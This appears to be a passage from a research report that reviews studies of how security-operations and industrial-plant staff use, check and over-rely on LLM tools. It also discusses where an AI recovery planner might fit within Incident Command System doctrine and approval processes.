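| Evidence opened before the decision | Whether the analyst had a chance to check |
| Decision, reason and time taken | Whether acceptance became faster or more automatic |
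| Number of requests waiting | Whether checking declined under pressure |
| A later verdict from someone who has not seen the AI's | Whether the accepted output was right |

Without the last field, nobody can tell which accepted outputs were wrong. Reopened tickets are a poor substitute because an attack that nobody discovers never causes a ticket to be reopened. Automatic scoring can also mislead. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), an AI blamed the wrong component for an outage but scored well because its answer shared many words with the correct one.

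Meta saves each of Diviner's investigations, including failed queries, and later scores them against the cause engineers established. Cases without enough evidence for a judgement count as neither successes nor failures. A SOC could record its analysts' steps in the same way and have a colleague recheck a random sample without seeing the AI's verdict.

At the error rate in Microsoft's test, a SOC would have to recheck about 1,100 "harmless" grades to find 30 wrong ones, which would take more than 180 hours at 10 minutes each. A plant has so few incidents that it would have to rely on exercises instead.

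Even a detailed log cannot show whether someone read the evidence they opened. Analysts who know that managers count opened pages as checks may just open more pages. The records will probably be more reliable if the SOC uses them to evaluate the tool rather than individual staff.

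## Interviews and surveys of security and plant staff

Only analysts can explain why they took the actions recorded in a log. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had used LLMs: 7 analysts, 9 security engineers, 6 managers and security chiefs, and 3 red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, the participants listed possible uses for LLMs on an online whiteboard, rated each for impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow for one, and then argued against their own design.

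### What security staff would let an LLM do

Thurner and colleagues sorted the answers into 15 uses in six areas. The table gives the main ones.

| Area | Participants' views |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Summarising threat reports, explaining unfamiliar logs and training recruits already work well |
| Communication | Helps to explain incidents to executives, but the gain is modest |
| Incident response | Drafting reports is useful and feasible, while automatic action divides opinion |
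| Security engineering | Good for starting a script, but detection rules require knowledge of the customer's systems |
| Incident analysis | Welcome as help with triage, but not as a replacement for the analyst's verdict |
| Detection | Promising for phishing, but too unpredictable and costly for raising alarms from raw logs |

Participants generally accepted LLMs for producing and explaining text but not for deciding whether an attack was under way. One red teamer said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." A security chief pointed out that the SOC produces millions of log entries a day, too many to feed to a language model.

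The paper describes incident analysis as a high-impact task that practitioners consider not yet feasible. However, participants thought a triage assistant that compared new alerts with old ones would be feasible and valuable. These views are compatible if the assistant makes suggestions and a person decides, an arrangement most participants preferred.

Participants also thought an LLM could check existing playbooks for overlooked risks, as long as people kept final responsibility. A recovery planner such as the one by Hammar and colleagues reverses these roles, with the AI writing the plan and a person reviewing it, so people who approve of AI review might still object to AI-written plans.

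One analyst considered it too risky to let an LLM act automatically. Another thought delay was the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument depends on the action being easy to undo, so it supports locking accounts automatically but not wiping servers or shutting down pumps.

### Why they blame their organisations

About half the participants attributed unreliable output to missing context. One manager's LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. An engineer blamed "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another said many customers have security products that work badly together or are only partly installed, which makes it hard to connect an LLM to their data.

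The university fieldwork partly supports this explanation. The companion built by Banstola and colleagues misjudged harmless tunnels because it lacked local knowledge, an error that better data would have prevented. But it also mistook an image request for an attack until someone told it to read traffic that was already available, and better data would not have prevented that error.

Participants were experts in security, not in language models, and one who used LLMs daily admitted not really knowing what they do in the background. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have blamed the wrong cause. The paper's peer reviewers also considered the relationship between an organisation's maturity and its use of LLMs an important omission.

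A SOC deciding what to buy needs to know which explanation is right. If the problem is missing context, a newer model will still flag the backups, and the money would be better spent on an accurate list of machines and scheduled jobs. Complaints about the models themselves may become outdated sooner, because models improved considerably during the 15 months of interviews, which began in January 2025.

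### From false alarms to missed attacks

Before LLMs, SOC staff complained mainly about false alarms. Participants in these interviews worried more that an LLM would label a real attack as harmless and an analyst would accept the label. A security chief also described this shift from false alarms to missed attacks.

An AI system can reduce the time analysts waste on false alerts but also cause them to miss real attacks. In an invented example, a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from real attacks. An LLM closes 900, including 2 of the real ones. Analysts then have only 100 alerts to examine, 8 of them real, but nobody investigates the other 2 attacks.

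A majority of participants wanted LLMs to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. In the example, a more cautious LLM might close only 600 alerts and send analysts one of the two missed attacks. Analysts would then have 400 alerts to review, 391 of them false. Parasuraman and Riley warned that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore a system, so too much caution could bring back the problem the LLM was supposed to solve.

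Participants attributed analysts' over-reliance on LLMs to inexperience, habit, exhaustion and the persuasive way LLMs present wrong answers, among other reasons. They also mentioned time pressure, which increased acceptance of bad advice in the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. Participants also suggested that analysts feel less personally accountable when an AI system shares the decision. This would be a serious problem for recovery plans, which depend partly on the approver's sense of responsibility for protection, but the interviews can't show how common it is.

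Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's mistakes. Others saw LLMs as most useful to junior staff. If both are right, junior staff gain the most from the output but are the least able to check it. One analyst feared that SOCs would eventually be staffed by a generation that could not work without LLMs, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

### Safeguards in theory and in practice

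Participants recommended many more safeguards than they used.

| Safeguard | What participants said | What they reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents before it answers | Almost all suggested it | One used it |
| Further training on security data | A remedy for most of the risks | Nobody had done it |
| Running the model on the organisation's own or private systems | Almost all thought it would easily reduce data leaks | 19 used commercial cloud services in the SOC |
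| Rules on what staff may enter | Essential | One security chief said employees sent data to private email accounts to use ChatGPT |
| Human review | Most insisted on it | Described as standing practice, but a few admitted not always checking |

Limited resources partly explain the gap. Participants who wanted to train a model said they lacked the data, money or expertise. One analyst called the effort disproportionate and preferred to wait for a product that worked immediately. Many also felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt LLMs before solving these problems.

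Participants disagreed about how useful explanations are. Many wanted reasons and sources so that they could check an answer, but one analyst said the sources are not always reliable, and an engineer said that an LLM can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. These doubts are consistent with Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation is useful only if it helps someone verify the claim.

One analyst described a rule that at least two people must approve a playbook before release. The same rule could apply to AI recovery plans, as long as the second person checks the evidence and not just the first person's signature. An engineer suggested having one AI agent look for another's mistakes. This might catch careless errors, but if both agents read the same incomplete logs, they could easily reach the same wrong conclusion.

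Priorities also varied by role. Managers emphasised the value of automation, while analysts emphasised the need for manual checks. Red teamers worried most about giving LLM tools powerful permissions. One had found a misconfigured Copilot that revealed every employee's salary. A recovery planner that can run commands would need much more dangerous permissions. However, the analyst who defended automatic account locking was an exception to this pattern, and Thurner and colleagues did not design the study to compare roles.

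### What people write on security forums

People may be franker when they aren't talking to a researcher. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about LLMs in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all came from one large forum, r/cybersecurity.

The uses people discussed differed from those they had adopted.

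| Use | Share of posts that discussed uses | Share of posts that described adopted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and incident response | 43% | 18% |
| Scripts and search queries | 27% | 28% |
| Reports and documentation | 26% | 26% |
| Threat analysis | 17% | 6% |

Triage attracted the most discussion, but people more often reported using LLMs for scripts and reports. Nath and colleagues suggest that these tasks give analysts more control and are easier to check. An analyst can run a script on test data before using it, which isn't possible with a triage verdict.

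Of 200 posts that described active use, 103 mentioned general-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT and 37 mentioned security products. Of 123 posts from people who were interested or still evaluating, 58 mentioned security products and 28 mentioned general-purpose LLMs. Analysts can try a chatbot on their own, but a security product needs a budget and access to company data, so managers have to be involved.

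Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to an LLM. In one, a self-described security chief wrote that the organisation's system assesses an incident's severity, then isolates computers or disables accounts without human approval. Most posters who discussed autonomy thought that LLMs still needed supervision. Earlier, in 2024, Roch and colleagues interviewed senior security leaders about AI autonomy and the division of work between AI and analysts. Those interviews are now mainly of historical interest, because LLM products for SOCs were only beginning to attract attention then.

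Eighteen posts praised LLMs for reducing false positives, but this praise is weak evidence against the interviewees' fear of missed attacks. Analysts notice immediately when their queue gets shorter, whereas they don't find out that the LLM dismissed a real attack until it does damage.

Ten posts complained about the work of correcting or checking output. One person's team had replaced its response software with an LLM workflow and now spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the LLM as dealing with incidents. Another person used an LLM to write search patterns for firewall rules and was unsure whether this saved any time once they had checked the results. The forum's many positive comments about speed do not show that such cases are rare, because people who save time on the first draft may not count the time they spend on review.

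Nath and colleagues could not verify anyone's job, and Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than other practitioners. The percentages are also shares of posts, not of people or organisations. The study is therefore better evidence of the range of uses than of how common each one is.

### What yes-or-no answers can show

Falowo and Bou Abdo (2025) surveyed 194 US security professionals in September and October 2025 for *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Respondents could answer only yes or no, and five of the questions directly concerned trust and delegation.

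| Question, in brief | Yes |
|---|---|
| Is your organisation integrating agentic AI into incident response? | 84% |
| Has automation significantly reduced detection or response times? | 92% |
| Do you trust AI decisions without human intervention in high-stakes incidents? | 13% |
| Would you support triage and containment without analyst oversight? | 37% |
| Do the benefits of AI-driven automation outweigh the risks of false positives and negatives? | 17% |

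If everyone answered every question, at least 67% of respondents work in organisations that are integrating agentic AI but don't themselves believe the benefits outweigh these risks. This fits what Thurner and colleagues heard about competitive pressure. Respondents were nearly three times as likely to support unsupervised triage and containment as to trust unsupervised decisions when the stakes are high. They evidently distinguished routine incidents from serious ones, and a plant's recovery plan would belong with the serious ones.

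The answers don't support much stronger conclusions than that. Falowo and Bou Abdo's figure of 84% for agentic AI exceeds the 79% in Crowley's survey who reported using any AI or machine learning, so their respondents may have understood "agentic" broadly or been unusually keen on AI. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and professional associations. They calculated that 140 responses would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but this assumes a random sample and a question that 10% of people answer yes to. An evenly divided question would need about 390 responses for the same margin, and a larger sample would not remove the bias from recruiting volunteers.

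Falowo and Bou Abdo also take the high figures for integration and faster response as a sign that the survey is valid. But these figures do not show that the organisations integrating agentic AI are the ones responding faster. If 84% of respondents say yes to one question and 92% to another, at least 76% must say yes to both, even if the answers are unrelated. To show a link, the researchers would need to compare response times before and after adoption, as Bono and colleagues did for Security Copilot.

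### What plant staff care about

OT staff work with different priorities. For *Understanding Operational Technology Personnel's Mindsets and Their Effect on Cybersecurity Perceptions*, Evripidou and Watson interviewed 72 people in OT security roles at 49 companies, most of them in the UK, about the operators, technicians and engineers they work with. The findings are largely second-hand, although at least 45 of the interviewees had considerable engineering or automation experience of their own. The findings also concern cybersecurity in general, so any implications for AI have to be inferred.

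According to the interviewees, plant staff put safety and uninterrupted operation first, and some receive bonuses tied to uptime. They often see security measures as a threat to production, and engineers tend to leave working equipment alone. Updates may have to wait for a maintenance period planned years ahead, and an update to critical equipment can require a new safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe to run. AI suppliers release new models every few months, so a plant that had approved one version of a planner might have to keep using it long after SOCs had switched to newer ones.

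Safety culture could also make it easier to reject bad advice. At some sites, anyone may stop a job that seems unsafe, without fear of punishment. A technician could use this right to challenge an AI's proposed restart. But stopping halfway through a recovery can be dangerous too, so the plan would need to list the points where it is safe to pause.

A planner can help only if someone suspects an attack. Interviewees said plant staff tend to assume equipment has failed for ordinary reasons, and may replace a faulty part before anyone investigates. One consultant noted that operating procedures cover starting up and shutting down a unit but not security. Some staff also believe their systems are cut off from the internet, too obscure to attack or of no interest to attackers. These beliefs could delay the call to the security team until the replaced part and the evidence it held are gone.

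Engineers and IT staff also stereotype each other, which adds to the difficulty. An automation manager contrasted the engineers' neatly labelled cabinets with an IT cabinet so full of loose cables that its door would not close, and joked that engineers regard IT people as "complete amateurs". If the IT department introduces a planner, such views may affect how plant staff judge it. Evripidou and Watson found that security specialists made more progress when they listened to plant staff and knew their working practices.

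Automation has already reduced the number of people available to review a plan. Interviewees said companies had cut plant staff and lost practical knowledge, and that the remaining workers had taken on more tasks. The process engineer who has to approve every AI action may therefore be one of the busiest people on the site.

### What plant security specialists say about automation

In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) ran two surveys about signs of attack in industrial systems. The first had 32 respondents, including academic researchers, and the second had 20 industry professionals. Both surveys compared people with automated detection, not with AI that recommends recovery steps.

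In the second survey, 19 of the 20 respondents favoured keeping a human in the loop when detecting and first analysing possible attacks, and 18 said that someone should validate automated alerts before considering further action. Only 12 thought people were better than automated systems at spotting anomalies. Some respondents therefore wanted human checks without thinking people were better at detection, perhaps because people and machines make different mistakes.

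Validation also needs evidence, which plants often lack. One respondent said that the devices closest to the machinery keep no meaningful security logs and don't record basics such as the network address a command came from. Another needed outside suppliers' approval to log on to equipment they owned or install security tools on it. In the first survey, 31 of 32 respondents said that data from field devices is highly likely to be lost if nobody captures it promptly.

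Hammar and colleagues' planner infers the state of a recovery from logs, so these gaps could lead it to mark a controller as clean when nobody knows whether it is. A reviewer could not correct this mistake from the same logs. A respondent in the first survey suggested having the process produce a second set of records to compare with the historian, the database that stores a plant's readings. The comparison could expose false readings if an attacker could not alter both.

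Knowledge gaps make the comparison harder. In the first survey, 30 respondents named difficulty telling legitimate activity from malicious behaviour as a security gap, and 27 named a lack of thorough knowledge of how the systems work. A respondent in the second survey said a change to a pump's settings might look routine to IT staff, but an OT engineer would recognise it as malicious. A rule that "a human" must validate an alert is too vague for a plant, because the security analyst and the engineer may each miss what the other would notice.

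### Why it is hard to follow plant teams over time

Neither Asiri and colleagues nor Evripidou and Watson followed the same people for months or years, so their results can't show whether a team comes to trust an AI planner more, spends less time on checks or loses manual skills. The chemical plant experiment in Turin lasted about two hours per person. The longest studies of AI use among security staff took place in SOCs, where the work and the risks differ from those in a plant.

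Getting access to staff is one obstacle. Asiri and colleagues wanted to hold interviews and focus groups, but all ten experts they approached declined, for reasons that included company privacy policies, fear of revealing weaknesses and concern about data protection law. The researchers switched to anonymous surveys, but 44 of the 76 people invited to the first one also declined. Evripidou and Watson completed 72 interviews, but many of their participants worked for consultancies and suppliers, and talking about attitudes is easier than letting a researcher watch a company handle an attack.

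Anonymity is also difficult in small industries. The UK has only about 25 water companies, according to Evripidou and Watson, so a detailed account of a major incident could identify the company even without its name. Many of their participants had recently changed jobs or did so soon after the interview. A study lasting several years would lose participants to such job changes, and those who stayed might differ from those who left.

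Safety rules out some of the most informative study designs. Researchers can't insert a wrong recommendation into a live recovery to see whether an engineer accepts it, or withhold a useful warning from half the crews. They also couldn't keep revising a tool in response to complaints, as the researchers at the university SOC did, if each change had to wait for a maintenance period. Serious incidents are also so rare that a team might use the planner only once or twice during the study.

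A more practical design would bring the same crew back to a simulator every few months and include some wrong recommendations from the planner. Between sessions, the planner could run on the plant's records without showing its output to operators, and engineers could compare its proposals with what the crew had done. This would reveal the planner's errors and any changes in how much the crew relies on it without putting anyone at risk, although people may behave more carefully in a simulator than on a night shift.

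### What people say they check

One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that experienced coworkers review an LLM's output and cross-check it by hand. A few other participants admitted that they do not always verify the output they use. Both accounts may be honest, since an organisation can require a check that busy staff sometimes skip. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check, even though the researchers promised anonymity and said they would not evaluate anyone's security practices.

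One manager described how staff might gradually stop reviewing an LLM's work. People use an LLM at home and find that it works, so they start to trust it at work too. They skip one review because it is easier, then another, until the LLM is making decisions without anyone noticing. If this happens, people could still describe themselves as careful reviewers because they never decided to stop reviewing carefully.

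General questions don't reveal this kind of change. When 18 of 20 OT specialists say that manual validation is necessary, they are stating a rule, which doesn't show how often they follow it. The phrase "human in the loop" is also vague, because it can describe both an engineer who tests a backup and one who only clicks "approve".

In a Reddit post, a senior analyst wrote that an LLM had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to less than 2, and described the team's approach as "trust but verify". The post does not give enough detail to tell whether analysts had spent most of the 45 minutes waiting or investigating. If they were mostly waiting, they could still be checking as much as before, but if they were mostly investigating, they can't now be doing the same checks themselves in under 2 minutes.

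None of these interviews or surveys compares people's answers with records of their own decisions, so the size of any difference is unknown. Researchers could ask analysts what evidence they opened before accepting their last ten recommendations, then check the logs for those cases. If an analyst remembered checking evidence in nine cases but the logs showed they had opened it in only six, they would have overreported by at least three cases, because they may not have read everything they opened.

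In a plant, an engineer may look at a gauge or telephone a field operator without leaving any record in the AI system, so a careful engineer could look careless in its logs. Researchers would need to compare the AI logs with radio calls, work permits and the control room's written log, though even a signed permit would not prove that anyone had looked at the gauge.

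## Incident command: doctrine, exercises and the place of an AI planner

A plant engineer who checks a gauge and finds the AI's plan is wrong still has to reach someone with the authority to change it. In a small incident, that may be a colleague in the same room. In a large one, security analysts, plant crews, managers and outside agencies all work at once. Many organisations then use the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard structure with one commander and defined roles for everyone else. ICS was designed for human teams, so an AI recovery planner has no obvious place in it.

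### How the Incident Command System works

Fire services in California developed the Incident Command System (ICS) in the 1970s, after wildfires in which crews from different agencies had struggled to work together. It is now part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains. Federal departments must follow NIMS, and the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* sets minimum training for staff who may take part in a response.

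FEMA's *Lesson 3*, part of an introductory course, describes 14 principles, several of which concern who gives orders. The incident commander sets specific, measurable objectives. Everyone else reports to only one supervisor, which prevents conflicting instructions. As a guideline, a supervisor should have about five subordinates, but the number can vary with the task and its hazards. If the group becomes too large to manage, the supervisor appoints others to lead part of it.

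Below the commander, the operations section carries out the work, while the planning section tracks the situation and prepares the next plan. Other sections handle supplies and finance. This division lets some people plan ahead while others handle the immediate response, but the two groups have to keep each other informed.

A safety officer reports to the commander, looks for dangers in proposed plans, and can stop an unsafe act without going through the usual chain of supervisors. At the water company, this officer could stop a technician from disconnecting a controller while someone was repairing the pump it drives.

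A response is divided into operational periods, often of 12 or 24 hours, and an incident action plan sets out the objectives, tactics and assignments for each. FEMA recommends a plan for every incident, but says a written one matters most when a response is complex, involves several agencies or will outlast one period. A handover to a new commander should include a briefing on everything essential to safe operations, and all staff should be told about the change.

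If several organisations have authority over an incident, they can form a unified command. A water company and the police, for example, could then agree on joint objectives while each kept its own powers.

### Versions for software outages and industrial plants

Software companies adapted the Incident Command System (ICS) for service outages. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, the incident commander assigns the work, and only the operations team may change the affected system. Other people handle planning and communication, and a shared document records the current state of the incident. The outgoing commander must hear the successor accept the role before leaving. Under these rules, an AI agent that can change the system would have to belong to the operations team.

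Aires (2026), in *Shift-AI*, describes a different set of boundaries for AI agents, used by a team at Mercedes-Benz.io, the carmaker's software company. The team divides an incident into three phases: finding the cause, limiting the damage and resolving the problem. An agent can help within a phase, but a person decides whether to move to the next. So far, the team has concentrated on finding causes.

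In one case, an agent investigated a faulty service and produced a plausible report, but the problem was in another service that the first had recently started to depend on. Nobody had given the agent the information linking the two. Such mistakes can waste time during an outage. In *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, an abstract for a conference talk, Redick (2026) recalls many outages in which teams lost valuable minutes chasing false positives. Neither Aires nor Redick gives figures, so their accounts only illustrate what can go wrong.

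Industrial companies have stayed closer to FEMA's original. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, adopted the ICS with CISA and response teams from more than 60 member companies, in a programme called ICS4ICS (Incident Command System for Industrial Control Systems). ISA announced credentials for cybersecurity first responders in July 2021 (ISA, 2021). The programme later held its first exercise at S4, an industrial security conference, according to the alliance's blog, *Building a Resilient World*.

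ICS4ICS uses FEMA's standard forms to record decisions and activities, according to slides from ISA (2022). This lets plant staff share a vocabulary and paperwork with the public agencies that arrive to help. Under the procedure in the slides, a team repeats its planning cycle about every six hours and a second team relieves it. These sources show that the programme exists and how it should work, but not whether plants that use it recover faster.

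The choice of people matters as well as the structure. In an article for SANS, the instructor Dean Parsons reports that organisations are almost twice as likely to demonstrate readiness for attacks on plant equipment if engineers, operators and field technicians take part in or lead their exercises. This is a survey correlation, and SANS sells training, but people who know the process would plausibly notice a plan that is safe for the computers but dangerous for the plant.

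### Who made the decisions in a Japanese exercise

In *Empirical Study of Information Sharing and Decision-Making in IT/OT Incident Response*, Nakayama, Koshijima and Watanabe (2025) examined how such groups communicate. They ran a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario without touching real equipment. The 119 trainees, from Japanese infrastructure companies and manufacturers, worked in 25 teams without AI and played the staff of a fictional company with a head office and a plant.

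The attack had three stages. The teams first found threats on office computers, then on the computers that supervise the plant. Finally, those computers could no longer control the plant. The researchers used the teams' records to map who had contacted whom. They also checked whether each team took two expected actions: isolating the networks that connect the company's sites, and either running the plant manually at reduced output or shutting it down.

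The table shows who made each decision. The counts follow from the published percentages, and CSIRT stands for computer security incident response team.

| Decision-maker | Isolated the networks | Reduced output manually or shut down |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRT | 9 teams | 1 team |
| Plant manager | 1 team | 15 teams |
| Senior management | 1 team | 5 teams |
| Others | 3 teams | 3 teams |
| No decision | 11 teams | 1 team |

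The CSIRT usually made the decision about the networks and the plant manager the one about the plant. The centre of communication also moved from the CSIRT to the plant manager as the physical danger grew. A recovery planner that sent all its proposals to the security team would therefore often fail to reach the person who has to decide about the plant, and the right recipient could change during an incident.

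Nakayama and colleagues also compared teams by their training. In the first stage, teams trained in both IT and OT security tended to have the head office's IT department contact the plant manager directly. Teams with only IT security training went through the plant's own IT section, and teams with basic training mostly followed the normal reporting hierarchy. Direct contact is compatible with the ICS, which lets people share information freely as long as orders go through their supervisors.

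The paper associates direct contact with faster decisions, but the researchers did not measure response times and say they make no causal claims. Their example of an early decision to run the plant manually comes from one of the nine teams with the most training. Three of the seven teams with basic training isolated the networks, compared with six of the nine with IT security training and five of the nine with both kinds. With so few teams, these differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence about who tends to decide is more useful, although trainees playing a plant manager may behave differently from a real one.

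### AI in emergency operations centres

An emergency operations centre is where officials coordinate resources and information for a response. Researchers are actively studying AI in these centres, but they mostly ask staff what they want or test tools without a command team.

*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes "technology exercises" held in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle in spring 2025. The participants included emergency managers, firefighters, police and utility staff. They identified problems in their work, then designed imaginary tools rather than testing real ones. They chose cards for what a tool could do, what it would look like and how people would control it. Facilitators also asked how each tool might be misused.

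The exercises produced 13 descriptions of possible technologies, including a shared real-time picture of an incident and a system that drafts public warnings. They focused on mitigation, which in emergency management means reducing risks before a disaster. Nobody had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice during a simulated emergency, so the results reflect what staff think would help without testing whether it does.

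Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026) identifies situation awareness for decision-making as emergency managers' main challenge. Most practitioners remain cautious about AI, partly because they can't see how it reaches its answers, according to *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study that draws on US workshops. A market study by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026), reports that buyers lack standardised information on how AI products perform in real emergency work.

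Two studies had people use an AI system. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a year spent with a university's emergency preparedness team. Over five rounds of design, the researchers built a simulation in which language models play members of a crowd, so that the team could explore how people might move and pass on information. The simulation is meant for preparation, and the team did not have to approve its actions during a live incident.

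In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), people assessed casualties through a drone, with and without an AI assistant. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the assistant, and rated it trustworthy and clear. However, the ratings cover only this task, not the work of reporting the drone's findings to a commander and agreeing on what to do.

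The wider research on human-AI teams has the same limitation. Many of the experiments listed in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) pair one person with one AI system. One search-and-rescue experiment on the list used teams of three that were formed only for the task and had no designated leader. An incident command may involve dozens of people, several layers of supervisors and successive shifts. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a recovery planner with a full command team.

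### Three positions for a planner

Without such experiments, the best guide is a general account of teamwork. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue that an automated team member should commit to common goals and warn the others when it can't do its part. Its teammates must be able to predict what it will do and redirect it. It should make its status and intentions obvious, help others notice what matters, and keep the effort of coordination low. The paper doesn't test these requirements, but they help identify where a planner could fail in an ICS response.

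Suppose malware reaches a workstation at the water treatment works, and the planner proposes cutting the link between the plant and office networks. This would block the attacker's route, but the control room also receives water levels from a distant reservoir over that link. Without them, someone would have to drive there to read the gauge. The table shows how the proposal would be handled under three possible arrangements.

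| Stage | Aide to the planning section | One responder's tool | Agent under operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The planner drafts the isolation for the next incident action plan | An analyst asks the planner how to stop the malware | The agent detects the malware and prepares a firewall change |
| Approval | The plant engineer and safety officer review it, and the commander approves the plan | The analyst's supervisor approves the request | The operations supervisor approves it, or the action plan already allows it |
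| Execution | Operations assigns a technician | The analyst changes the firewall | The agent changes the firewall |
| Report | The technician tells operations, and planning updates the planner | The analyst tells the supervisor and updates the ticket | The agent records the change, and the supervisor tells planning and the control room |

The failures described below are predictions from the doctrine, because no study has tested these arrangements with a recovery planner.

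As an aide to the planning section, the planner has no direct control over equipment, and several people see its proposal before anyone acts. The plant engineer can point out the missing reservoir readings, and the commander can send a driver first. However, the malware may spread while the proposal waits for a planning meeting. Each reviewer may also assume that another has checked the evidence. For example, the safety officer might consider only the danger to staff and leave the malware report to the security team, while the security team assumes that the planning section has verified it.

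Shared awareness could fail after approval. Suppose operations postpones the isolation by an hour so that the driver can reach the reservoir first, but nobody updates the planner. The planner marks the plant as contained and proposes reconnecting a cleaned office server, which the attacker can still reach through the open link. The planning section would need to confirm with operations before marking any step as complete.

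When one analyst uses the planner as a personal tool, the advice arrives sooner but the organisation has less control over it. The supervisor may see a firewall change request without knowing that an AI proposed it or that nobody has consulted the plant engineer. Another analyst, working from different logs, may get a plan that keeps the link open to collect evidence. Both analysts could follow the chain of command and still work against each other.

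This arrangement can also arise without a management decision, because staff can open a chatbot on their own. FEMA warns that people and equipment that arrive unrequested can overburden the commander, and unrequested AI plans could have a similar effect. At the end of the shift, the analyst's questions and the rejected alternatives may remain in a private chat history that the next analyst cannot open, leaving no explanation of the plan. Requiring analysts to label AI proposals and save them in the ticket would help, as long as they still do so under pressure.

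As an agent under operations, the planner can cut the link within seconds, but the control room may learn about it only when the reservoir readings stop. An operator could then mistake the isolation for part of the attack. The planner could warn the control room before it acts and, for some actions, wait for a reply.

An AI agent also needs one supervisor. If the operations chief tells the agent to keep the link closed and a security manager tells it to reopen the link, obeying the latest message would defeat the purpose of a single chain of command. The safety officer is an exception and needs a way to stop the agent directly. Stopping it should prevent further actions, but reversing what it has already done may be a separate and riskier decision. If it has closed the valves on one of two supply lines, for example, the crew may have to finish or undo the sequence by hand.

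The guideline of five subordinates per supervisor is little help with agents, because one agent may request more approvals in an hour than five people would. A supervisor's capacity to review requests is a better limit than the number of agents. Aires argues that every agent needs a named person accountable for its output. The supervisor is the obvious choice within the command structure, regardless of who is legally responsible.

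### When plans change faster than approvals

An AI planner and a command team may work at very different speeds. Shell's *IMH Navigator*, an unofficial web version of the oil company's incident handbook, gives a timeline for 12-hour operational periods in which a new action plan takes effect about nine hours after the response starts. ISA's expected six-hour cycle is faster but still slow for software that can revise its plan whenever new logs arrive.

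Suppose a planner issues a new version of its plan every 10 minutes, or 36 in a six-hour period, and the commander needs half an hour to review one. By the time the commander signs it, three newer versions exist. The same thing would happen if the commander started again with the latest. The commander could keep up with the planner only by signing the newest version without reviewing it.

Not all planners are this fast. The one that Gao, Chen and Li tested could complete only three or four plans in six hours. A planner this slow is less likely than a fast one to overwhelm its reviewers, but operations may have changed the network before a plan is ready, leaving the plan out of date.

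Mixing versions of a plan is dangerous. For example, step 3 might be "copy the server's drive" in version 4 and "wipe the server's drive" in version 5. If the commander approves step 3 from version 4 and a technician opens version 5, the technician may wipe the drive and destroy evidence, believing the commander approved it. Each approval should therefore identify the plan's version and the exact action, and the execution tool should block any action that does not match.

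A command team could also keep the approved plan fixed for the period while the planner works on the next one. The planner would interrupt only if, for instance, the attacker reached another site, an approved action failed or new evidence made the plan unsafe. This resembles existing practice, in which the operations chief can adjust tactics mid-period when conditions change. The reviewer would see only the changed actions, with the evidence for each change.

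The weakness is in the choice of triggers. Triggers that are too sensitive will keep interrupting the commander, but if they are not sensitive enough, the team may keep following a plan whose assumptions have failed. They could also miss small changes that add up. The planner might delay one server's recovery by 10 minutes in each of 12 revisions, a total of two hours, without any single change seeming important. To catch this, triggers would have to compare the latest version with the approved one, not just with the previous version.

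Shift changes add another risk. SANS reports that almost 20% of affected industrial facilities needed more than a month to recover fully. A 30-day recovery with six-hour periods would have 120 planning cycles and nearly as many handovers, although teams usually lengthen the periods as an incident stabilizes. FEMA's handover briefing would also have to cover which steps people have confirmed, which of the planner's assumptions they have corrected, and which of its actions have yet to run.

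### Approving actions in advance

Command teams can avoid some delays by deciding before an incident, or at the start of an operational period, which actions can go ahead without a further decision. They can pre-approve particular actions, base the level of approval on how reversible an action is, or state the commander's intent and leave the details to others.

Pre-approval works like a conditional order. The water company might decide that an agent can cut the plant's link to the office network if the agent finds malware on a plant workstation and the control room confirms that it can run the process locally. The security team and engineers can debate this rule calmly and test it in an exercise. During an attack, the agent only has to check whether the conditions hold.

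However, the rule may be out of date. If engineers wrote it before the company started sending reservoir levels over the same link, its conditions don't protect those readings. An attacker who learns the rule could also plant harmless malware to make the company cut its own connection. An expiry date and a second source of evidence reduce these risks, but checking the second source uses some of the time that pre-approval was meant to save.

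Teams can base approval requirements on whether an action is reversible without listing every possible action. Aires recommends explicit human approval for irreversible or high-impact actions, while people can supervise lower-risk, reversible ones as they happen. Aires adds that the choice between approval and supervision should not depend on how polished the system looks in a demonstration.

Reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. A technician can reconnect a water plant's network link in a minute, but if the reservoir overflows while nobody can see its level, reconnecting the link won't bring the water back. An action can also become harder to reverse over time. Restarting a pump may be simple after five minutes but require a long safety procedure after an hour. Several reversible actions can also be dangerous together, as when an agent isolates one pumping station after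 another until the control room can't see any of them.

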